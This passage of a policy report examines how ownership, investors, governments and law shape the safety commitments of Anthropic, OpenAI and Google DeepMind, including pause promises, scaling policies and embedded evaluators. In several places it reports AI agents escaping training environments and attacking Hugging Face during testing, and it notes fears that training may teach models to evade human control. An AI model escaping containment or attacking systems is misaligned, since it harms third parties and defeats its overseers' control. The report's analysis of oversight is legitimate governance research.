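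Fortune (2026) expected the largest investors to have more influence than the roughly 270 others. If Amazon did press for a compromise, it failed, since Anthropic refused to back down. Amazon did not punish the company afterwards, and bought another $10 billion of its stock in the following quarter. Some investors thought that giving in would alienate employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of its stance, so there were commercial arguments on both sides.

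The other case is Musk's SpaceXAI, which agreed in May 2026 to lease Anthropic its Colossus 1 data center. Musk wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and had been impressed, then added, in a post that Willison quotes, that his company could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This condition appears to press Anthropic for more safety, but Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. Musk is also a competitor, and his record does not make him an obvious judge. Euronews (2026) reported that his chatbot Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days early in 2026.

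Euronews could not confirm that the condition is in the contract. Whether it is will hardly matter from 2027, when SpaceXAI will be able to end the agreements on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. According to Gizmodo, Musk said his company had asked for the short term. Anthropic expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month for this capacity by the end of 2026, more than half its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. SpaceXAI could therefore put more pressure on Anthropic at short notice than any of its other large suppliers could, although SpaceXAI would lose that income by ending the agreements. It also has less to lose than Amazon and Google from a fall in Anthropic's value because, unlike them, it is not a large shareholder.

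The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence about Google and Amazon than about Microsoft, because no lawsuit like Musk's has forced Anthropic's investors to hand over their messages.

### What the competition authorities found

In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate either Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic as a merger. It cleared Amazon's in September because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal thresholds, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon could influence the company. In November it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It later found that Microsoft had acquired that level of influence over OpenAI.

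These decisions concerned much smaller relationships than today's. Amazon had then invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $2 billion. A new review would have to consider $51 billion of investment and at least $231 billion of promised spending. It might reach the same conclusion about Google's influence, since Anthropic has also gained suppliers and a great deal of cash, but the 2024 finding is not enough to show that it would.

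In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on the partnerships of Microsoft with OpenAI and of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received large stakes, shares of revenue, and in some cases consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for the developers to change suppliers. They also warned that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that rivals lack.

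The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It supports the idea that an investor can gain influence by contract when its shares carry none, but it focused on competition and did not examine whether anyone had used that influence on a safety decision. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as head of the FTC, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic partly agrees in its prospectus, which describes the conflicts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

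### The conditions on DeepMind's sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, already thought their work might one day be dangerous and asked for conditions before selling. Google reportedly agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance uses and to set up an ethics board.

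In a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, Hal Hodson reported that an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built, and that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. Google never published the agreement or a list of the board's members.

The ethics board reportedly met only once, in 2015, when Musk hosted it at SpaceX's headquarters. By the end of that year Musk had helped found OpenAI, a competitor. The board then faded away, and no outsider was in a position to object, because the agreement was between Google and people who now worked for Google. OpenAI's promises to California are stronger in this respect, because a public official can sue OpenAI over them.

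### The bid for independence and the 2023 merger

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to regain some of the control they had sold to Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind informed its staff of this that spring.

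DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power with Google. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of money on that scale. The founders had no votes to use against Google. They could have threatened to leave with their staff, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, but Google would have kept the technology and much of the computing power they needed.

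In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its AI work. DeepMind lost what remained of its independence, but Hassabis, as head of the combined Google DeepMind, took charge of the models that Google's products depend on. His views on safety probably carry more weight inside Google now than when he ran a research company at a distance from Google's business.

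Hassabis does not have the final say, however. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Pichai answers to a board that Larry Page and Sergey Brin can in effect choose. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case before the company makes a model with dangerous capabilities generally available. The bodies it names include a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which Legg leads, and a compliance council at Google. Their members work for Google, and Pichai could replace them. No outside trust or foundation can halt a release.

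### Did ownership weaken DeepMind's safeguards?

Apart from the ethics board, the clearest loss was in health care. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outside reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals and report on it publicly. In November 2018 Google announced it was taking over DeepMind's main health team, and the panel ended. DeepMind had promised that patients' data would never be linked to Google's products. It said hospitals would keep control of the data after the move, but the panel could no longer check such assurances.

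The ban on military use has also weakened. About 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to TIME. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, and argued there that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. He may have changed his mind, as founders of independent companies also do, but because Google owns DeepMind, he could not have kept the old rule for DeepMind's models even if he had wanted to.

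DeepMind has also restricted publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months to protect Google's competitive position. The reported motive was commercial, although secrecy can serve safety when a paper would help people misuse a model. The delays make DeepMind's work harder for outsiders to check.

Google funded DeepMind for nearly a decade before most of the laboratory's work earned much money, and some of that work was on safety. In 2017, researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, including Shane Legg, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, published early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers later used to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. DeepMind has also released tools that let outside researchers study what happens inside a model. A start-up that had to raise money every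 year might have cut such work first.

An owner that pays for safety research can still ignore its results, so the funding does not make up for the lost checks. Still, the funding makes it doubtful that DeepMind would have been safer as an independent company. Even OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, took Microsoft's money within four years of its founding.

Google was also the more cautious company for much of this time. It declined to release its chatbot in 2021, and DeepMind kept its own, Sparrow, as a research project in 2022. Both companies moved much faster after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a commitment made at an international summit. Google owned all of DeepMind before and after ChatGPT, so competition explains the change of pace better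 than ownership does.

Ownership better explains which labs could resist pressure to loosen their limits on military use. Anthropic kept its limits in 2026 against the US government's wishes, while Google and Amazon, which compete with it, held large stakes in the company and supplied much of its computing power. DeepMind's founders had a promise about military use from Google, which bought the lab, but had no way to enforce it once Google changed its policy.

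## Whether a leading developer would hand over control by choice or under order

DeepMind's founders sold control in return for money, computing power and promises. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), without being paid to do so, if a careful rival was about to build it first.

### The promise to stop and assist

The promise takes effect if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project nears AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would then stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

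Nearly every term can be disputed. OpenAI did not specify whose values count or how a project would prove that it was safety-conscious. Assistance could mean anything from sharing research to handing over chips and staff. The condition "before we do" is hard to apply unless one project is clearly ahead, so while OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, OpenAI can say that it expects to get there first.

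According to Christiano, OpenAI had predicted by September 2026 that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. The Charter's test concerns most economically valuable work, not just AI research, but a system that could do all of an AI researcher's job would probably come close to meeting it. If OpenAI might get that far in 18 months, a rival a few months behind could arguably already meet the Charter's two-year trigger.

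OpenAI has not named anyone to decide when it should step aside for a competitor. The decision would fall to its management by default, so Altman would have to conclude that a competitor deserved to win. The foundation could replace directors who refused to step aside. If stepping aside counted as a safety and security issue, the directors would also have to disregard the cost to shareholders.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) cited it, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives sound. OpenAI has since dropped the cap. The promise is also missing from the five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April. The closest statement there is that Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious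 safety problems before going further. Euronews concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It also quoted a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold alone. Someone who believes that has a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, not to help a single rival build AGI first.

But Altman also committed in *Our principles* to being "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he announced no change to this one. The Charter was still online in June, and OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general require the company to adopt it. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered Not For Private Gain, which asked in September what the company had done to prepare to keep the promise. A company that seriously expected to hand its work to a competitor within two years would need a plan, and OpenAI has shown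 no sign of having one.

### Why each developer waits for the other

Suppose two invented developers, Aster and Birch, are equally advanced, and both think a slower pace would be safer. The table shows Aster's score for each outcome, counting both safety and business. Birch's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Aster slows | 10 | 0 |
| Aster races | 8 | 4 |

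If Birch slows, Aster does best by slowing too, because it values safety more than a lead. If Birch races, Aster does best by racing, because by slowing alone it would lose customers and influence while most of the danger remained. Suppose Aster puts the chance that Birch will slow at 50%. Slowing is then worth 5 on average and racing 6, so Aster races. Birch reasons the same way, and they end up with 4 each instead of the 10 each would get if both slowed. Aster would have to be more than two-thirds sure that Birch would slow before slowing became its better choice.

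Verification can change the result without making either company more trusting. If inspectors reported a breach within weeks, Aster could speed up again before it had fallen far behind, and being deceived might leave it with 3 points instead of 0. At the same 50% odds, slowing would then be worth 6.5 points, while racing would be worth at most 6.

A shared limit with a penalty is stronger still. If Aster lost 5 points for breaking the limit, it would get 3 from racing when Birch slowed and minus 1 when Birch raced, so slowing would be better either way. The penalty would work even if Aster secretly preferred a lead to mutual caution, valuing the lead at 12 points instead of 8. Inspectors with no power to punish might fail against such a company.

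More competitors make trust harder. Each of the five leading developers has four rivals, not counting the Chinese developers, and one rival racing could be enough to spoil an agreement. If Aster were 90% sure, independently, that each rival would keep the agreement, it would be only 65.6% sure that all four would, slightly less than it needs.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would favour a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark also proposed a way to verify that competitors were respecting a slowdown, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that no treaty obliges anyone to accept such limits.

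Some people reject the idea of waiting. In November the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, criticised campaigners who mainly want developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Applied to the example, his argument disputes the zero for slowing alone. Refusing to take part may be right in itself, and a developer that stopped publicly might also persuade others to follow.

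Christiano takes a position between them. He thinks that developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down, but that only domestic and international coordination would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Each company has slowed down alone for short periods. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI paused again in September, when another agent escaped from a training environment. That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

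Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Amodei, disclosed this on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

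Amodei published this eleven days after Anthropic's listing, and the new public shareholders could not have overruled him. This modestly supports the argument that founders with secure control can act cautiously. The support would be stronger if the delay had been long enough for Anthropic to lose its place among the leaders.

### The limits proposed in November 2026

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree to limit how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's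 control over its future.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower scores are better. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where to set this limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Without a checker or a penalty, the proposal does not yet provide what Aster and Birch lack.

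Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the company's curve for pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

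The last objection is the most serious for safety. A developer that had reached the limit could stop pretraining and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, which Christiano fears may teach systems to evade human control. A limit on loss would therefore need a second limit that covered the finished model. Kaplan's objections may also suit Anthropic. A perplexity limit would hurt whichever company relied most on pretraining, so each company has a commercial reason to prefer a different measure.

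OpenAI has already given up some secrecy by publishing its scores. Pachocki acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Under an agreed limit, OpenAI would also lose the freedom to train a stronger model whenever it could afford to. It would keep its business, its board and the right to sell any model below the limit. Unless an outsider judged the safeguards, it would also decide when it was ready for the next step.

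Anthropic disclosed similar information by publishing its own curve. It has not accepted a limit on loss, but it has adopted its own rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants to stop a new model from immediately improving its successor. Anthropic can still sell the model during those two weeks, and it can end the rule because it calls it an experiment.

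Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks a 14-day waiting period would be an effective brake. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughably small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, so the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total. The rules Amodei wants from legislators refer to a period of more than 60 days, which would add about a year over six generations.

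Neither company offers to stop. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

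Anthropic's promise to stop has the same weakness as OpenAI's promise to assist, because the people who would lose most by keeping it decide whether its condition has been met. An outside judge would help. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's legislative proposals include evaluators inside each developer with access like an employee's. The companies would be handing over some control if these evaluators could also stop a training run, but evaluators who could only report would be more like the inspectors in the example.

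### When the government withdrew Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology foreign countries and people may receive, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

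Anthropic's founders did not yet have their 50.1% of the vote in June, but having it would have made no difference, because no majority of shareholders or directors can authorise a company to break the law. The founders could have complied, negotiated or sued, and a lawsuit would probably have lasted longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable.

Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand to lift its limits on military use. The Pentagon was a customer whose business Anthropic could choose to lose, but the Commerce Department had power over the product itself. Founders' votes are more useful against indirect pressure than against a legal order, for instance if officials press investors to replace a chief executive they dislike. The votes also let founders refuse a request that has no legal force, such as the one OpenAI accepted.

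The order took only one decision away from Anthropic, which kept its directors, its research and the models themselves. But a government that can withdraw a model once can threaten to do it again, and a developer that expects this may ask permission before every important release. The government would then have a lasting veto over those releases, even if Congress never passed a licensing law.

It is much harder to establish whether the withdrawal served safety. The models returned after less than three weeks, which would be reassuring if officials had identified a danger and Anthropic had fixed it, but less so if the two sides had simply reached a deal. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model has to meet. An official with an unpublished standard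 could withhold a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had been uncooperative.

Withdrawing a model from customers reduces the chance that one of them will misuse it, but it also takes the model away from people who use it to find and repair security flaws. OpenAI argues that frontier AI can now give defenders a temporary advantage. Withdrawal also does nothing about dangers inside the developer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and a developer barred from selling a model may still use it to build the next one.

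Two days before the order, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested nearly the reverse in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that if developers really wanted to slow self-improvement, the one with the top-ranked model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access. Howard does not want a slowdown, and his rule would be awkward to apply when two companies are tied. But it is aimed at the race between developers, which a ban on sales barely affects.

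The June order also singled out one company, which put Anthropic in the same position as Aster if it slowed alone, except that Anthropic had no choice. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 may have reduced Anthropic's disadvantage a little. A government could instead apply one published limit to every developer and punish those that broke it, which would remove much of the reason to race. The Commerce Department has shown that the US government can use its existing powers to make a leading developer obey, at least for a few weeks. It has no such power over developers in China, where a common limit would need the Chinese government's agreement.

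## Which safety commitments survive a change of control

A company that bought a leading AI developer would inherit its safety commitments and could cancel many of them at the first board meeting. How long each one lasted would depend on whose agreement the new owner needed to change it. The table lists the easiest to undo first.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Who can change it | Does it bind a buyer of the whole company? |
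|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the trust | Only until the buyer's directors rewrite it |
| Board resolution | The OpenAI Foundation's written consent on its safety committee's powers | The foundation's directors, by another vote | Only while the foundation keeps its power over the company |
| Charter clause | Anthropic's trust share | The holders whose consent the charter requires | Only if the sale leaves the trust share in place |
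| Contract | The safety committee's right of approval at OpenAI | Both parties together | Yes, if the other party stays independent and insists on it |
| Agreement with an attorney general | OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California | Both sides together | Yes, but much of it depends on the foundation keeping its special shares |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | The legislature, or Congress by overriding state law | Yes |

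OpenAI has not published the foundation's resolution, although Not For Private Gain has asked it to. The directors could replace the resolution at any meeting, but OpenAI has promised to notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, so it is harder to undo quietly than most resolutions. Contracts can also be weaker than they look. Google's agreement with DeepMind's founders achieved little because the people who might have enforced it had become Google's employees.

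The most demanding promises, such as stopping work on a dangerous model, are mostly in published policies, near the top of the table. The statutes at the bottom apply no matter who owns the developer, but they mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents.

### How the policies changed without a change of owner

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

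Anthropic then loosened several smaller promises. In October 2024, having just missed a testing deadline by three days, it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

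Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, in Version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Admitting the problem was more honest than keeping the old wording and defining the higher safeguards so loosely that Anthropic was sure to comply. But a new owner who wanted to weaken the policy further could give the same three reasons.

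Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that would come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by automated research. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It makes no such promise if a competitor without strong safeguards is level with it, when the pressure to hurry would be greatest.

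The procedure for changing the policy is much the same as in 2024, and the trust still has no veto. If Anthropic followed that procedure in February 2026, the board approved dropping the pause commitment before trust appointees held a majority of its seats. They gained a majority in April, and two weeks later Version 3.2 of the policy gave the trustees the right to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The timing may be a coincidence. The new right is less secure than the trust's power to choose directors, because it exists only in a policy that the board can amend.

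Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, has also changed without a change of owner. Google can revise it without approval from a trust or foundation, and did so in February and September 2025. The February revision described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google reasoned that its own precautions would protect society only if others took them too. The September revision added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

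OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025, six months before its restructuring. It lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. All three leading developers have now made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do, and none of them changed hands first, so a safety policy can weaken without a sale.

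Developers can also be more cautious than their policies require. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei described his company's recent steps as voluntary. Voluntary caution is the least likely to survive a change of control, because it depends on the people in charge and a successor could end it without changing any policy.

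### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has had two safety frameworks since May 2026. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy Californian and European law.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous models | Requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model | Bars deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
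| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Legal force | A voluntary policy | OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, so a breach can bring penalties |

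Not For Private Gain argues that the newer document is weaker, which is fair for most of the rows, though not for manipulation. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* announcement, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond current legal requirements. A company has a good reason to keep its legal promises narrow, since it can then try stricter rules without risking a fine each time it revises them. But this means a new owner could abandon the stricter document and still comply with the one that carries penalties.

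The procedure for changing the legal document would not stop a new owner either. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's lawyers oversee updates and present material ones to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons. To block an update, the committee would have to rely on its separate contract with the company.

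The voluntary framework has also been slow to keep up with OpenAI's models. OpenAI intended to add safeguards for the "Critical" level before any model reached it, but *Not For Private Gain* found that Astra reached that level first. OpenAI had to devise the safeguards while it was preparing the release. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. An owner looking for savings would notice an expense of that size.

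### What the law requires of any owner

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

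New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. ARI (2026), an American AI policy advocacy group, counted three states with laws requiring safety frameworks by August 2026.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires the provider of a model that poses systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, wherever the provider is based. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company. A new owner could withdraw a developer's signature, but the developer would then have to show in some other way that it complied.

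The maximum penalties differ enormously. California's is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission, which gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026, can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year.

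Under all these laws, developers write their own safety frameworks, which leaves a large gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria because legislators increasingly rely on them to hold companies to account. SB 53 requires developers to follow their current framework, but they can replace it as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A new owner could therefore weaken a framework and release a model under the new terms before explaining the change.

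SB 53's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The Hugging Face attack may not qualify, since it injured nobody and began in a test. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on other laws.

Legislators can undo all this, and the developers are trying to shape what replaces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says that OpenAI's federal blueprint would write the main state laws into federal law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for more than the states require, including regular risk reports and independent evaluators, and says that federal law should override state law only on the safety questions the federal law covers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought that a leaked draft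 of Anthropic's bill would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Laws and policies are hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can see what it does. Developers used to let outsiders test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees.

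In September 2026 Altman promised "employee-like access" after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The pilot that OpenAI announced in November offers less. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks from early December to study how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report. However, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, can ask for redactions, and has barred Transluce from publishing results about models that are only in internal use, which are the models that escaped in July. The full findings will go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which should give the committee information that does not pass through management first.

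Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential condition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI also cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers.

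Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. An assessor who could read staff discussions might have asked about the messages between agents that preceded the July attack.

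None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. The agreements would probably still bind OpenAI after a sale, since a company remains a party to its contracts when its shareholders change, but they run for weeks or months and a new owner could decline to renew them. They are most useful as a record, because if Transluce and Apollo describe OpenAI's safeguards in detail now, outsiders can compare them with the safeguards under a later owner. Amodei, whose company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, wants legislation to require them, which would move this commitment from the middle of the table to the bottom.

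### Three changes of control

If the founders left, written safety commitments would survive better than voluntary practices. No policy, contract or law would lapse at OpenAI if Altman left. The foundation's directors would choose the board that appointed his successor, who would take over his power to decide on releases. At Anthropic the trust would gain influence if enough founders left, and its directors would have to approve any change to the scaling policy. But the next chief executive could end the company's voluntary delays without anyone's approval, and might lack the authority with staff that helps a founder defend an unpopular pause.

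If a technology company bought a non-voting one-third stake in the developer, every commitment in the table would remain in force and nobody would have to approve a change to any of them. Amazon and Google together are already close to this position at Anthropic. The risk is that management changes the policies to keep a supplier or investor happy, and the published policy is the easiest to change. The purchase agreement could also give the investor early access to models, as Microsoft's licence did before Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India. A cautious board should insist that its own release rules apply to any model the developer hands over.

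The guardians at both Anthropic and OpenAI could refuse a sale of the whole company, but if they agreed, the buyer would choose the directors and could replace the safety policy with its own. If Google bought a small developer with no serious safeguards, though, Google's framework would probably be an improvement. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so such a purchase could also bring a developer with sales below $500 million under the law's main duties.

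A buyer of OpenAI or Anthropic would be more likely to remove safeguards than add them, since few large companies have a trust or foundation above their management. California's memorandum would still bind OpenAI as a company, but the safety committee would lose most of its power if the foundation had given up its special shares. The trust or foundation would have its best chance to protect the commitments before it agreed to the sale, when it could demand a long-term contract that an independent party had the right to enforce. Unilever's agreement with Ben & Jerry's was a contract of this kind.

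### Safety duties as a condition of a merger

A government could make the same demand before allowing a purchase. It could require the buyer to keep the developer's safety framework as a minimum, preserve its safety committee and pay for an independent monitor. The buyer is unusually willing to make promises at that point because it wants the deal to close.

The attorneys general had this kind of leverage over OpenAI's restructuring only because OpenAI was a charity. Competition authorities review ordinary mergers. American law lets them challenge a merger that may substantially reduce competition, but a court would be unlikely to block one merely because the buyer had a weaker safety policy. Britain's government can attach conditions to some AI acquisitions on national security grounds, and the United States can do the same when the buyer is foreign. Neither power was designed to preserve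 a company's promises about loss of control over AI, so preserving them reliably would require new legislation.

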